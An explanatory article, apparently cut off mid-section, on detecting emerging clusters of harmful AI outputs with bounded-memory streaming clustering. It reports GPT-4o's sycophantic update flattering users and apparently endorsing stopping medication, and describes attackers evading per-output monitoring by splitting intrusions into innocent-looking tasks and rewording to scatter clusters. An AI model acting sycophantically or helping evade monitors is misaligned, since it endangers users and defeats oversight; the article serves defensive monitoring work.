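# Detecting new clusters of harmful AI outputs as they arrive

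## The task: finding a new kind of harm in a stream too large to store

Companies that offer AI models to the public usually check what the models write, commonly with a classifier, which is a second, often smaller model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. The company blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold or sends it to a reviewer. Developers train the classifier on labeled examples of known kinds of harmful text, such as weapon instructions or encouragement of self-harm.

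A deployed model may later start to produce a kind of harmful output that those examples did not include. A model update, a change in what people use the service for, or a trick shared among users can cause this. If the new outputs resemble each other, they form a new group, and an algorithm can search for that group without any description of the harm. The algorithm must do this as millions of outputs arrive, keeping only a small summary of the earlier ones.

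The stream is the sequence of outputs, or of transcripts that contain them, and the algorithm processes each item once, in order of arrival. In work on safety filters, "stream" can instead mean the text of a single answer. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) introduces StreamGuard, a "streaming" filter that uses the opening of an answer to predict how harmful the rest is likely to be. The filter still judges each answer separately.

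### What a filter misses when it scores each output alone

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that caused a harm its tests did not cover. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the evaluations before launch generally looked good and a trial with a small number of users went well, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy specifically. Staff recognised the problem from live use two days after the rollout finished, and started a full rollback the next day. A BBC article by Gerken, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, relayed a Reddit user's claim that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop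 taking medication. OpenAI declined to comment on that case.

So live traffic revealed what the tests had missed. But the episode is weaker evidence for clustering than for monitoring live traffic in general, because a change of tone that affects answers on every subject may not form a compact group. Comparing average behaviour before and after the update might find such a change sooner.

Harm also gets through when each output looks minor. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers targeted roughly thirty organisations and broke into a handful. Their software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, gave these to separate instances of Claude and collected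 the results across sessions. Each task appeared legitimate in isolation. The attackers also claimed to work for a cybersecurity firm testing defences. At the peak they sent thousands of requests, often several a second, and the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes that investigation as stitching together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic published little about how it made the connections, and the rate of requests may have mattered as much as any similarity between them. Someone had to connect the evidence, but the case doesn't show whether a clustering algorithm would have done so. Anthropic wrote afterwards that it was still working on new methods for detecting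 large distributed attacks.

Pooling similar outputs should make faint signals easier to detect. Suppose a classifier gives harmless outputs an average score of 0.10, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 0.10, and gives a new kind of harmful output 0.20 on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of harmless outputs score 0.20 or higher, so a threshold there is useless. But the average of 200 harmless scores typically differs from 0.10 by only 0.10/√200, or about 0.007. A group of 200 outputs that averages 0.20 is about fourteen times that far from 0.10. This calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent, which they are not for similar texts. A classifier that scores one harmless question about insulin too high will probably score the next one too high as well. The real gain is therefore smaller, by an amount that depends on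 the classifier.

### Ten million outputs a day

A hypothetical service produces 10 million outputs a day. Starting one day, 200 of its daily outputs advise users to stop taking prescribed medication. The advice is polite and fluent, and nobody trained the service's classifier on anything like it.

Ten million outputs a day is a modest figure. OpenAI has more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026), and if one in a hundred of them received one answer a day, that would make ten million. Even at this size, the harmful outputs are one in 50,000. Reviewers who read 1,000 randomly chosen outputs a day would find one of them every 50 days on average, and would have no reason to think it part of a pattern.

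To find new clusters, an algorithm needs to measure how similar outputs are. It usually does this by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get nearby points. A cluster is a group of points closer to one another than to the rest, under a specified distance measure and grouping rule. An emerging cluster is one whose members were absent or negligible earlier in the stream and now keep arriving. The definition requires continued arrivals because a burst of odd outputs that never recurs may need no response.

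Suppose each embedding has 1,024 numbers of 4 bytes each. One output then takes 4,096 bytes, and a day's outputs take about 41 GB. If the monitor keeps only 50,000 centres, stored points that each stand for a cluster, it needs about 205 MB.

A day's 41 GB of embeddings would fit on a laptop's disk, and a large company could afford to store the 15 TB that would accumulate in a year. Searching them is harder. The simplest way to establish that an output is unlike everything before it is to compare it with every earlier output. That takes about 50 trillion comparisons over the first day alone, against 500 billion if each output is compared only with the 50,000 cluster centres. After thirty days, each new output would have to be compared with 300 million earlier ones, or still with only 50,000 centres. Indexes can shorten the search, but the stored data keeps growing. The task therefore requires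 bounded memory, which is storage that depends on the number of clusters tracked and hardly or not at all on the length of the stream.

The saving has a drawback, because size alone will not reveal the medication cluster in the example. Ten million outputs a day spread over 50,000 centres average 200 per centre, and the medication cluster is about that large.

### Unusual, new as a group, harmful

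Discussions of monitoring often run together three judgements that need different evidence.

An output is unusual when it lies far from what the service normally handles. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that companies need to monitor deployed applications for security threats in addition to using testing and guardrails (the kind of filters described above). One signal they propose is an embedding outlier score, the distance from an input's embedding to clusters of past benign queries. They expect hostile inputs to fall outside the region of everyday queries frequently, which is plausible for some disguised requests. The medication advice would probably score low, because it resembles many ordinary answers about tablets, doses and side effects. Harmless but odd outputs would score high. If reviewers read only the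 most unusual 0.1% of outputs, they would still have 10,000 a day to read.

Whether a group of outputs is new depends on how many there are and when they appear. When a manufacturer releases a phone, thousands of people ask a chatbot about it that week. No single answer is strange, but there were none last month, so the group meets the definition of an emerging cluster even though it is harmless.

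Whether an output is harmful depends on its content and on a policy about content, so it can't be determined from distances between points alone. Instructions for a well-known poison are harmful even though they are neither unusual nor new, and an ordinary classifier is the right tool for detecting them. A clustering algorithm can establish that a group of outputs is new, but a person or another model then has to read some of them and decide whether they are harmful. Most of the groups the algorithm finds will be about harmless topics, such as phones, football results and homework set in the same week, so the number of groups that reviewers can read limits how sensitive the algorithm can usefully be.

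### Origins in news monitoring

Researchers studied this problem in news stories before they studied it in chatbot outputs. From September 1996 to October 1997, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a study of how to find and follow new events in a stream of news. In *Topic Detection and Tracking Pilot Study*, Allan, Carbonell and colleagues (1998) defined one of the study's tasks, on-line new event detection, as reading stories in sequence and deciding whether each is the first to discuss a new event before looking at the next. Later researchers called this first-story detection. The test collection held nearly 16,000 Reuters and CNN stories, in which annotators had marked every mention of 25 chosen events.

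The team at Carnegie Mellon University used one-pass clustering with bounded memory, a method engineers would still recognise today. It turned each story into a list of weighted word counts and kept a list of past clusters, each represented by its average point. A new story joined the most similar cluster if the similarity passed a threshold, and otherwise started its own. When the list exceeded a fixed size, the system dropped the oldest cluster. A separate threshold determined whether to announce a new event.

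It did not work very well, and neither did the competing methods. The run with the fewest misses, from the University of Massachusetts, missed 50% of new events and raised false alarms on 1.34% of the other stories. On 10 million outputs a day, 1.34% would be 134,000 false alarms. That rate came from word counts in 1997 and is a poor guide to the accuracy of modern embeddings, but any rate that looks small on a test collection should be multiplied by the daily volume in the same way.

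In the study, a clustering method from Dragon Systems, a speech-recognition company, worked well when it passed over the stories several times. On a single pass, it cut the collection into runs of about 50 consecutive stories and treated each run as a cluster. Allan and colleagues traced this to the distance measure, which compared each story with the cluster as it would look with that story included. Adding a story to a small cluster shifted the cluster so far towards that story that almost any story seemed close. Dragon had to change the measure because a method that sees each item in a stream only once cannot go back to correct a bad assignment.

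One open question Allan and colleagues listed was whether a short wait would help. They thought two or three stories that arrive close together, are strongly related to each other and are unlike anything earlier would be a very good sign of a new event. The target then becomes the first small group instead of the first item, which suits safety monitoring. A newsroom loses its advantage by waiting, but a safety operator gains a good deal of certainty. In the medication example, waiting for 20 similar outputs takes about two and a half hours, by which time 20 people have received the advice.

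In *Streaming First Story Detection with Application to Twitter* (2010), Petrović, Osborne and Lavrenko applied the task to a much larger stream of about 160 million posts. They used locality-sensitive hashing, which assigns texts to buckets by random projections so that similar texts tend to share a bucket, and compared each new post only with the posts in its own buckets. They capped the size of each bucket and discarded the oldest posts, which kept time and memory per post constant. They also found that novelty alone was too weak a signal on Twitter, where many posts are unlike any earlier post but of no interest, so they linked similar posts into threads and looked for the threads that grew fastest.

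### The parts of a monitor

A monitor for model outputs has four parts that run in order: embed, summarise, detect and judge. Brown and colleagues built a similar system for attacks spread over many accounts, while Anthropic's Clio clusters stored conversations in batches instead of one at a time.

The first part computes the embedding, and it matters which text is embedded. The answer "Yes, you can stop taking them" is alarming if the question was about heart tablets but harmless if it was about vitamin sweets. An embedding of the answer without the question may put both cases in the same place.

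The monitor then updates its summary by finding the stored centre nearest to the new point. If that centre is close enough, the monitor adds the output to its running count. Otherwise, it opens a new centre. It can then discard the embedding, but it needs to keep a few sample texts for each centre so that reviewers have something to read besides a count and an average point. Ten samples of 2,000 bytes for each of 50,000 centres add about 1 GB, so storage is still bounded.

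Detection compares recent counts with older ones. If the harmful medication advice has its own centre, that centre's count goes from zero to 200 in a day. If the advice is instead assigned to a centre that already represents 5,000 ordinary answers about medication, the count rises by only 4%, to 5,200, and normal day-to-day variation can easily hide the increase. The detection step cannot separate the two groups afterwards, because the summary has already merged them and the individual points are gone.

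Finally, a reviewer or a language model prompted with the operator's policy reads the sample texts from the flagged cluster and decides whether they are harmful. If they are, developers can label them and train an ordinary classifier to catch the rest.

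## Turning outputs into points, and what the distance must satisfy

Before a monitor can find the medication cluster, its designers have to choose which text to embed. That choice determines which outputs count as similar.

An embedding of the output alone puts answers that read alike near each other. This works when the advice is explicit ("you can stop your blood pressure tablets once you feel well"). But a chatbot's answers share features such as stock openings and disclaimers, so they may all look somewhat alike. Adding the prompt shows what a bare "yes" refers to, but a long prompt can outweigh the answer. If a user pastes in a ten-page hospital leaflet and gets two sentences back, the embedding mostly reflects the leaflet, and a harmful answer ends up near harmless ones about the same leaflet.

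When each point represents a whole transcript, conversations count as similar if they cover the same topics. This suits harm that builds up over many turns. It also suits agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, because any one of their outputs may be a single innocent-looking command. But one harmful turn in a forty-turn conversation barely changes the point's position.

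Embedding models limit the length of text they accept, so an engineer may split a long transcript into passages, embed each one and average the results. Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, show that averaging can remove the differences between documents. They constructed documents in which every vector came with its exact opposite, so the averages cancelled out and all documents were about equally far from any query. Real transcripts contain no such opposites, so the loss should be milder. The Chamfer distance matches each passage of one text with the closest passage of the other and adds up the distances. In the paper's tests on real search data, it kept much more contrast between near and far texts.

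The operator can instead have a model write a one-sentence summary of each exchange, such as "advises the user to stop taking prescribed medication", and embed the summary. Summaries remove differences in wording, length and language, but they also leave out whatever the summarising model treats as unimportant. If the summary of that exchange reads "answers a question about blood pressure tablets", clustering has no information about the harmful advice. The operator can't tell the model to mention a kind of harm that nobody has thought of yet. At 10 million outputs a day, the extra model calls are also expensive.

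Most published tests of such monitors embed something other than outputs. Brown and colleagues embedded the user's request together with the agent's context so far. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes a monitor that turns each account's queries into a profile of topics and looks for groups of accounts that are jointly unusual. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) uses newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. It is reasonable to infer that these results carry over to outputs alone, since embedding models process all text in the same way, but a chatbot's uniform style could make its outputs harder to tell apart than its users' questions.

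### Why cosine distance is not a metric

Systems usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Cosine distance" usually means 1 minus this similarity.

Most guarantees for clustering algorithms assume a metric, which is a distance with three properties. It is symmetric, so the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x. It is zero only between identical points. It obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so a detour through y is never shorter than the direct route. A monitor with a small memory relies on the triangle inequality because it compares outputs with centres rather than with each other. If two outputs each lie within a distance r of the same centre, they are at most 2r apart.

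Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, breaks this rule. Take three vectors that point in the directions 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so the middle vector is at a distance of 0.5 from each of the others. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so the outer two are 1.5 apart, which is more than the total distance of 1 through the middle vector. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) gives the general reason, which is that a function of the angle that starts at zero and curves upwards violates the triangle inequality. For small angles, cosine distance is about half the square of the angle, so doubling the angle roughly quadruples the distance.

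Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, discusses two replacements that are metrics: the angle itself, and the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between vectors scaled to length 1. The Euclidean distance equals √(2 − 2s), where s is the cosine similarity. In the example it gives 1, 1 and √3, or about 1.73, which is less than 1 + 1, so the inequality holds.

The same formula converts a similarity threshold of 0.8 to a distance threshold of √0.4, or about 0.63. A higher similarity always means a smaller distance, so both measures pick the same nearest centre and a monitor that compares by cosine can continue to do so. However, a cluster with a threshold that looks strict can contain pairs of outputs that have little in common. Two outputs that each have a similarity of 0.8 to the centre lie about 37 degrees from it, so they can be 74 degrees apart, with a similarity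 of only 0.28. Someone who wrongly treats cosine distance as a metric would add 0.2 and 0.2 and conclude that the two outputs have a similarity of at least 0.6 to each other.

Using cosine distance anyway does limited damage. It is half the squared Euclidean distance, so the distance between two points is never more than twice the length of a path through a third, and many proofs still hold with worse constants. Two practical details can do more harm. First, the average of several unit vectors is shorter than 1, so the monitor has to rescale a centre after each update or the conversion to 0.63 no longer holds. Second, the Chamfer distance has advantages for long transcripts but isn't symmetric. If one text is a single passage and another contains that passage plus a second one, the distance is zero in one direction and positive in the other.

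### Doubling dimension and the number of centres

The triangle inequality limits how far apart the members of a cluster can be, but not how many clusters the monitor will need. Theorists bound that number using the doubling dimension. If a ball is the set of all points within a given distance of a chosen point, the doubling dimension is the smallest D such that 2^D balls of half the radius can cover any ball. Two half-length segments cover a segment of a line, so a line has D = 1. Covering a disc takes seven discs of half its radius, so the plane has a D of about 3. In ordinary space with d dimensions, D is proportional to d, as Goranci, Henzinger and colleagues (2019) note in *Fully Dynamic k-Center Clustering in Doubling Metrics*.

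Memory can grow exponentially with D because each halving of the radius multiplies the number of balls by up to 2^D. Unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so one ball of radius 2 contains every output. Halving the radius twice gives at most 4^D balls of radius 0.5, which is small enough for a threshold of 0.63. With D = 5, about a thousand centres suffice. With D = 10 the bound is about a million, and with D = 20 it is about a trillion, more outputs than the example service would produce in 250 years. If D were 1,024, the bound would have 617 digits, so this kind of guarantee is useful for 1,024-dimensional embeddings only if the data occupy far fewer effective dimensions.

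Mo, Song and Ding (2024), in *Towards Metric DBSCAN*, prove a bound of this form for a method that groups points by density. The number of centres grows as (Δ/r)^D, where Δ is the largest distance between ordinary points and r is the radius, plus one centre for each outlier. They assume a low doubling dimension for the ordinary points only, so outliers can lie anywhere. They note that the real number of centres is usually much lower than the bound, because real clusters seldom fill a ball. The outlier term matters more for a monitor. If 0.1% of 10 million outputs a day resemble no other output, they open 10,000 centres a day and fill a memory of 50,000 centres in five days, unless the monitor deletes centres that attract no further outputs.

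Some algorithms avoid the exponential factor by accepting a coarser result. *k-Center Clustering with Outliers in Sliding Windows* (Pellizzoni, Pietracaprina and Pucci, 2022) describes one whose memory depends on the number of centres and outliers but not on D. It covers the recent points within a radius that is a constant factor larger than the best possible. Bringing that factor close to 3 takes extra memory that is exponential in D. With a larger radius, a monitor is more likely to put the medication advice in the same cluster as ordinary answers about tablets.

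### Distance concentration

Many dimensions also reduce the contrast between near and far points. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points whose coordinates follow a bell curve. In 300 dimensions, no distance is below 20 and most are around 25, because the squared distance is a sum of 300 independent terms whose variation largely averages out. In 3 dimensions, the variation does not average out, and some pairs lie very close together.

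Lakshman and colleagues set out the exact condition, which goes back to a 1999 paper by Beyer and others. If the variance of the distances divided by the square of their mean tends to zero as dimensions increase, the farthest point becomes hardly more distant than the nearest. In 2009, Durrant and Kabán proved the converse for sufficiently large data sets, showing that some contrast remains if this ratio does not tend to zero.

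If embeddings were random unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions, nearly all pairs would have a similarity within 0.1 of zero and a distance of about 1.41. No output would come within 0.63 of another, so each would become its own centre. Switching between cosine and Euclidean distance would not help. The two are closely related, which is why Schubert calls it a myth that cosine similarity is better suited to high-dimensional data.

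Searching text embeddings works largely because they are not random. Lakshman and colleagues ran two popular search methods on a million vectors. On random vectors, the methods missed many true nearest neighbours, and 32 dimensions were already enough to reduce accuracy. On vectors from five distinct clusters, accuracy held up as dimensions increased. This suggests that embeddings can separate outputs about medication from outputs about football. It is weaker evidence that they can separate bad medication advice from good, because clusters can be far apart even when the points within each one are hard to distinguish.

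Embeddings of unrelated texts can also be too close together. According to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), Ethayarajh found in 2019 that vectors from the language models BERT and GPT-2 sit in a narrow cone, so even two random sentences look similar. A similarity threshold of 0.8 might therefore merge unrelated outputs with one model and separate paraphrases with another. An operator has to set the threshold by looking at the similarities of ordinary pairs of outputs under the model in use.

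### How many dimensions text embeddings use

The intrinsic dimension of a set of embeddings is roughly the number of directions in which the points really vary. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) estimated it for 10,000 English Wikipedia texts embedded with several models. They used the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, which tends to be closer to 1 in higher dimensions. For models with 1,024-dimensional embeddings, the estimates ranged from about 17 to 42.

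The estimated dimension depended heavily on the instruction given to the embedding model. Many recent models accept a short prompt that describes the task. For one model with 4,096 dimensions, the estimate on the same texts was 16 with clustering prompts and 81 with prompts for search queries. A monitor should need fewer centres with clustering prompts, because there are fewer dimensions to cover. But the higher estimates came from tasks that depend on fine differences in meaning, such as search, and the difference between harmful and harmless medication advice may be one of those.

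Maghrebi, Eslami and Dayan (2026), in *A Power Law in Logarithm's Clothing*, applied another estimator to a million points at a time and got an effective dimension of about 30 for Wikipedia texts in 768 dimensions and 46 for scientific texts in 1,536. In most of their eight data sets the estimate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of points, because each new point can reveal a direction not covered by the earlier ones. In one large text collection it almost levelled off. This complicates monitoring, because the memory use of Mo and colleagues' streaming method is independent of the stream's length only if D stays constant. On most of these data sets, the effective dimension was still rising at the largest size measured.

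The estimates above describe typical neighbourhoods, whereas the doubling dimension depends on the worst ball anywhere in the data, so none of them measures it. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) also warns that different estimators capture different aspects of the data and are not directly comparable. Computing the doubling dimension exactly is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large data sets. *Fast-Convergent Proximity Graphs for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) cites studies that found the doubling dimension is often smaller than the number of coordinates, then assumes that it is constant, as is common in this literature.

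*Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) notes that any set of n points has a doubling dimension of at most log₂ n, rounded up. For a day's 10 million outputs, that limit is 24. It doesn't help much, because it reflects the fact that n centres always suffice for n points. Even if D were as low as 17, the bound from the previous section would allow 17 billion centres. The theory explains how a small memory could be enough, but the operator has to measure on its own traffic whether 50,000 centres are enough.

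### Whether one kind of harm forms one cluster

These results all concern the geometry of points, and none implies that harmful outputs of one kind lie close together and apart from harmless ones. The approach depends on this assumption, and whether it holds can vary with the embedding model and the kind of harm.

A trained classifier can separate toxic from polite comments even if their embeddings don't form separate clusters. Tsukagoshi and Sasano trained simple classifiers on embeddings for five tasks, including recognising toxic comments. The best model averaged 76.3 with only the first two of its 3,584 dimensions, slightly above the 75.7 that an older model reached with all 1,024. So a few numbers can carry a lot of information about a label. But the average also covers product and film reviews, and the classifiers learned which direction separates the classes from labelled examples,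 which a clustering algorithm doesn't have. If most of the distance between comments comes from their topic, a toxic comment about football lies closer to a polite one about football than to a toxic one about politics, and the clusters will be football and politics.

More direct evidence comes from Brown and colleagues, who let a team attack their monitor and plotted the results. In some clusters, more than 80% of the transcripts belonged to a single family of attack. The plot highlights only those clusters, so it does not show how many were mixed. The families also differ in strategy, such as posing as ordinary code review, and a difference in strategy may be easier to recognise than a difference in harm.

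The first case is one harm expressed in different words. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) reports on 3,000 variations of a medical text written by a language model. Their embeddings had an intrinsic dimension of roughly 4 to 32, out of 768, depending on the model and how much randomness it was allowed. Rewordings therefore vary in few directions, but this doesn't show how far apart they lie. Brown and colleagues' attackers did split an attack across neighbouring clusters by changing vocabulary and file names.

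Languages could cause a wider split. Suppose the 200 daily outputs that advise stopping medication are spread evenly over ten languages. If the embedding model places translations together, the monitor sees one cluster and collects 20 examples in about two and a half hours. If the model groups texts by language, there are ten clusters, and each takes a full day to reach 20. Tsukagoshi and Sasano's tests used English data sets almost throughout, so they don't show which is more likely. An operator can find out with little work by translating a few hundred known harmful outputs and counting how many translations stay within 0.63 of their originals.

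Two texts are harder to separate when they share a topic and only one is harmful. "You can stop taking your heart tablets once you feel better" and "Don't stop taking your heart tablets, even if you feel better" share nearly all their words. Suppose their similarity is 0.9, a distance of about 0.45. With a threshold of 0.8, the harmful sentence is assigned to the same centre as the harmless one, and its 200 daily copies go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary answers.

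A stricter similarity threshold improves the second case but makes the first worse, because it also separates rewordings of the same harm. It also raises the bound on the number of centres. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 halves the distance from 0.63 to 0.32, which multiplies the bound by 2^D, or 131,072 when D = 17.

Another remedy is to add information that the embedding lacks. Lakshman and colleagues study searches that add a fixed penalty to the distance when two items have different labels, and they prove that a large enough penalty restores contrast. A monitor could use the same penalty to separate outputs with different classifier verdicts. The penalized distance is still a metric as long as each output has one label and the penalty applies whenever labels differ. But the added contrast is only as reliable as the labels, and the operator can't rely on the classifier's verdicts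 for a new kind of harm.

### Changing the embedding model

Only testing can show which model separates such cases best, and the answer changes as new models come out. Gupta and colleagues compared six kinds of embedding by how strongly cluster sizes responded to changes in the mix of texts. Three performed well on all three data sets, but none was consistently the best. An operator will therefore want to upgrade the model from time to time, and every upgrade invalidates the stored centres.

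A centre is a list of numbers that has meaning only under the model that produced it. Maghrebi and colleagues explain that vector databases have to embed queries and stored items with the same model for this reason. Another model may produce lists of a different length, so the comparison fails and somebody notices. If the lengths match, the monitor goes on computing meaningless distances. Most new outputs will probably lie far from every old centre, making all the traffic look like emerging clusters. Changing the embedding prompt can have a similar but smaller effect, so the operator should keep both the model and the prompt fixed.

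The discarded embeddings can't be converted, but the sample texts kept for reviewers can be embedded again. With ten samples for each of 50,000 centres, that is 500,000 texts, or 5% of one day's traffic. Each new centre is then the average of ten samples instead of everything in the old cluster. The counts are also less reliable, because if the new model splits an old cluster of 5,000 answers in two, ten samples give only a rough idea of how to divide the count. A half given too small a share will look as if it is growing.

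It is safer to run the old and new monitors side by side, perhaps for a month, until the new one has its own record of what is normal. This doubles the cost of embedding during that time. Some developers train several models to share one embedding space. Voyage AI describes its Voyage 4 models this way, and Brown and colleagues used them in most of their experiments. With such models, the operator might be able to keep the existing centres when moving to a larger model in the same family, but would have to recheck the threshold. Moving to another developer's model would still mean starting again.

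## Covering the stream with a fixed number of centres

The summary step described earlier follows the distance-threshold rule. An output farther than r from every stored centre starts a new cluster, and any other output joins its nearest centre. The operator does not have to guess how many kinds of output will arrive. Brown and colleagues' monitor works this way, but it also occasionally merges clusters and has no stated cap on their number.

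The rule alone does not limit memory use. If outputs arrive at positions 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on along a line and r is 1, each one opens a centre, so n outputs produce n centres. Embeddings lie in a bounded region, but the number of centres that can fit there grows exponentially with the doubling dimension.

The order of arrival also matters. Suppose 1,023 outputs each have a similarity of 0.8 to one typical answer but differ from it in unrelated ways, so any two of them have a similarity of only 0.64. This is possible in embeddings with 1,024 numbers. With a similarity threshold of 0.8, one centre covers them all if the typical answer arrives first, but the rule opens 1,023 centres if it arrives last. Charikar, Chekuri and colleagues (2004), in *Incremental Clustering and Dynamic Information Retrieval*, note that in a general metric space, no method that sorts points into clusters of a fixed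 size as they arrive can guarantee to keep the number of clusters within any fixed multiple of the smallest possible number.

### The k-center objective

The alternative is to fix the number of centres, k, and let the radius grow when it has to. For a set C of at most k centres, the cost is the largest distance from any point to its nearest centre:

cost(C) = max over points x of (min over centres c in C of d(x, c))

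The k-center problem is to choose the set C of k centres that minimises the largest distance from any point to its nearest centre. This minimum is the optimal radius. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing a radius less than twice the optimum, even with every point in memory. Algorithms therefore come with an approximation factor, the largest multiple of the optimal radius they can produce. A method by Gonzalez achieves a factor of 2 by repeatedly choosing the point farthest from the centres chosen so far, but it needs all the data stored, so a monitor that has discarded its old outputs can't use it.

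An obvious way to keep k centres for a stream is to merge the two closest whenever there are k + 1. Charikar and colleagues proved that this can produce a cluster 2k − 1 times as wide as necessary, or 99,999 times for 50,000 centres. Each merger joins two centres that are close together, but a long series of mergers can put outputs that are far apart in the same cluster.

### The doubling algorithm

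Charikar, Chekuri, Feder and Motwani first presented a better method, the doubling algorithm, in 1997. It merges centres only when r doubles, so the errors from successive mergers can't pile up. Beame (2014), in *Streaming using Coresets. Clustering*, gives a compact version, which in essence runs as follows:

1. Start with a small r, such as half the smallest distance between any two of the first k + 1 distinct points.
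2. Compare each new point with the centres. If the nearest is within 2r, add the point to that centre's count. Otherwise make the point a new centre.
3. If there are now k + 1 centres, double r. Go through the centres from oldest to newest and keep each one that is more than r from every centre already kept. Merge each of the others into a kept centre within r of it.
4. Repeat step 3 until at most k centres remain.

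The factor of 8 follows from three facts.

The centres are always more than r apart. A new centre opens only if it is more than 2r from the others, and step 3 keeps only centres that are more than the new r apart.

Every point seen so far is within 2r of a centre, although the algorithm has discarded most of those points. Let s be the value of r before a doubling, so the new r is 2s. A point x then lay within 2s of its centre c. If step 3 merges c into another centre c′, the two centres are at most 2s apart. The triangle inequality, in its first use, gives

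d(x, c′) ≤ d(x, c) + d(c, c′) ≤ 2s + 2s = 4s = 2r.

No other choice of k centres can do much better. Just before the latest doubling, there were k + 1 centres more than r/2 apart. Wherever someone places k centres, at least two of those k + 1 points, p and q, must share the same nearest centre z. The triangle inequality, in its second use, gives

r/2 < d(p, q) ≤ d(p, z) + d(z, q).

At least one of the two distances on the right is therefore more than r/4, so the optimal radius exceeds r/4. The algorithm covers everything within 2r, which is less than eight times the optimum. (Before any doubling, the first k + 1 points are at least 2r apart, so the optimum is at least r and the bound holds easily.)

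Both uses fail for raw cosine distance, which weakens the bounds. The upper bound on coverage distance rises from 2r to about 12r, and the lower bound on the optimum falls from r/4 to r/8.

A sharper proof could not lower the factor, because Charikar and colleagues describe an input that reaches it. On this input, their original version merges k + 1 points, all at distance 1 from each other, into one cluster and then accepts any point within 4 of its centre. Two later points lie 4 from all the earlier ones and 8 from each other. Both join the cluster, which becomes 8 wide, even though k − 1 slots are free. Giving each of the two points its own centre would leave no cluster wider than 1.

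McCutchen and Khuller, in *Streaming Algorithms for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and with Anonymity*, run several copies side by side, each starting at a slightly different r, and use the best result. This brings the factor as close to 2 as the available memory allows. By their formula, 20 copies that each multiply r by 10 instead of 2 achieve a factor of about 2.5, using 20 times the memory of a single copy.

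### How a new cluster disappears

Suppose embeddings are positions on a line, r is 1 and the monitor can keep at most four centres. It has already placed centres at 0, 20 and 40 for harmless outputs. A new harmful cluster then appears at 46. The nearest centre is 6 away, which is more than 2r, so the monitor gives the cluster the fourth centre and its own count.

Now one stray output arrives at 400, making five centres. The algorithm doubles r to 2 and then to 4, but merges nothing because the closest centres, 40 and 46, are 6 apart. When it doubles r to 8, it merges 46 into 40, leaving centres at 0, 20, 40 and 400.

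Any output within 16 of a centre now joins it. The ranges around 0, 20 and 40 overlap and together cover −16 to 56, so a new cluster in that region can no longer get its own centre, however many outputs it has. A single stray output uses one of the four centres and has made the summary coarser for all the others.

With k = 3, the clusters merge even without a stray. The first output at 46 creates a fourth centre, so r rises from 1 to 8 and 46 immediately merges with 40. The harmful cluster never gets its own count, and its daily arrivals slightly increase the count of a harmless neighbour.

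The algorithm meets its guarantee in both cases. After the merger, outputs at 46 are 6 from their centre, and the guarantee permits 16. An optimal algorithm would merge the same clusters. The best four centres for 0, 20, 40, 46 and 400 include one at 43, which gives a radius of 3, while joining any other pair gives a radius of at least 10. The k-center objective depends only on the largest distance from a point to its centre, not on a cluster's size or the date of its first member. Good coverage therefore does not mean that a new cluster stays visible, and a better approximation factor would not change that.

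A forced doubling is a useful signal because it happens only when the stream has produced k + 1 points more than r apart, which leaves the monitor without enough centres at its current level of detail. With k = 3, the first member of the harmful cluster forced the doubling. With k = 4, the stray forced it, but this caused a merger involving the harmful cluster. A monitor should therefore report the output that forced the doubling and the centres that merged, with their sample texts.

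Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Online k-means Clustering on Arbitrary Data Streams*, use the doubling algorithm as a gauge in a similar way. They run it in the background of another clustering method, treat a sharp rise in its objective value as a change in the scale of the data, and then replace old centres. They aim to keep the total squared distance low, and their test is far too insensitive for embeddings. After 10 million points, the objective value has to reach about 50,000 times its level at the previous change of scale, whereas a monitor would have to react to a single doubling.

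The monitor can also write every merger to disk. McCutchen and Khuller note that this record lets someone list the members of any cluster later without reading the stream again. In the example, it would preserve the history of the cluster at 46 up to the merger. Outputs that arrive at 46 afterwards go straight into the cluster at 40, so the record can't separate them from the rest of that cluster.

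With embeddings, r can double only a very few times. Suppose 2r starts at 0.63, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.8. One doubling raises it to 1.26, a similarity of 0.2, at which answers about tablets and answers about football might share a centre. A second raises it to 2.53, after which no output can open a centre, because two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart. An operator would probably do better to hold r fixed, treat the need for centre k + 1 as a warning, and then add memory or delete centres that have stopped receiving outputs.

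### Setting stray outputs aside
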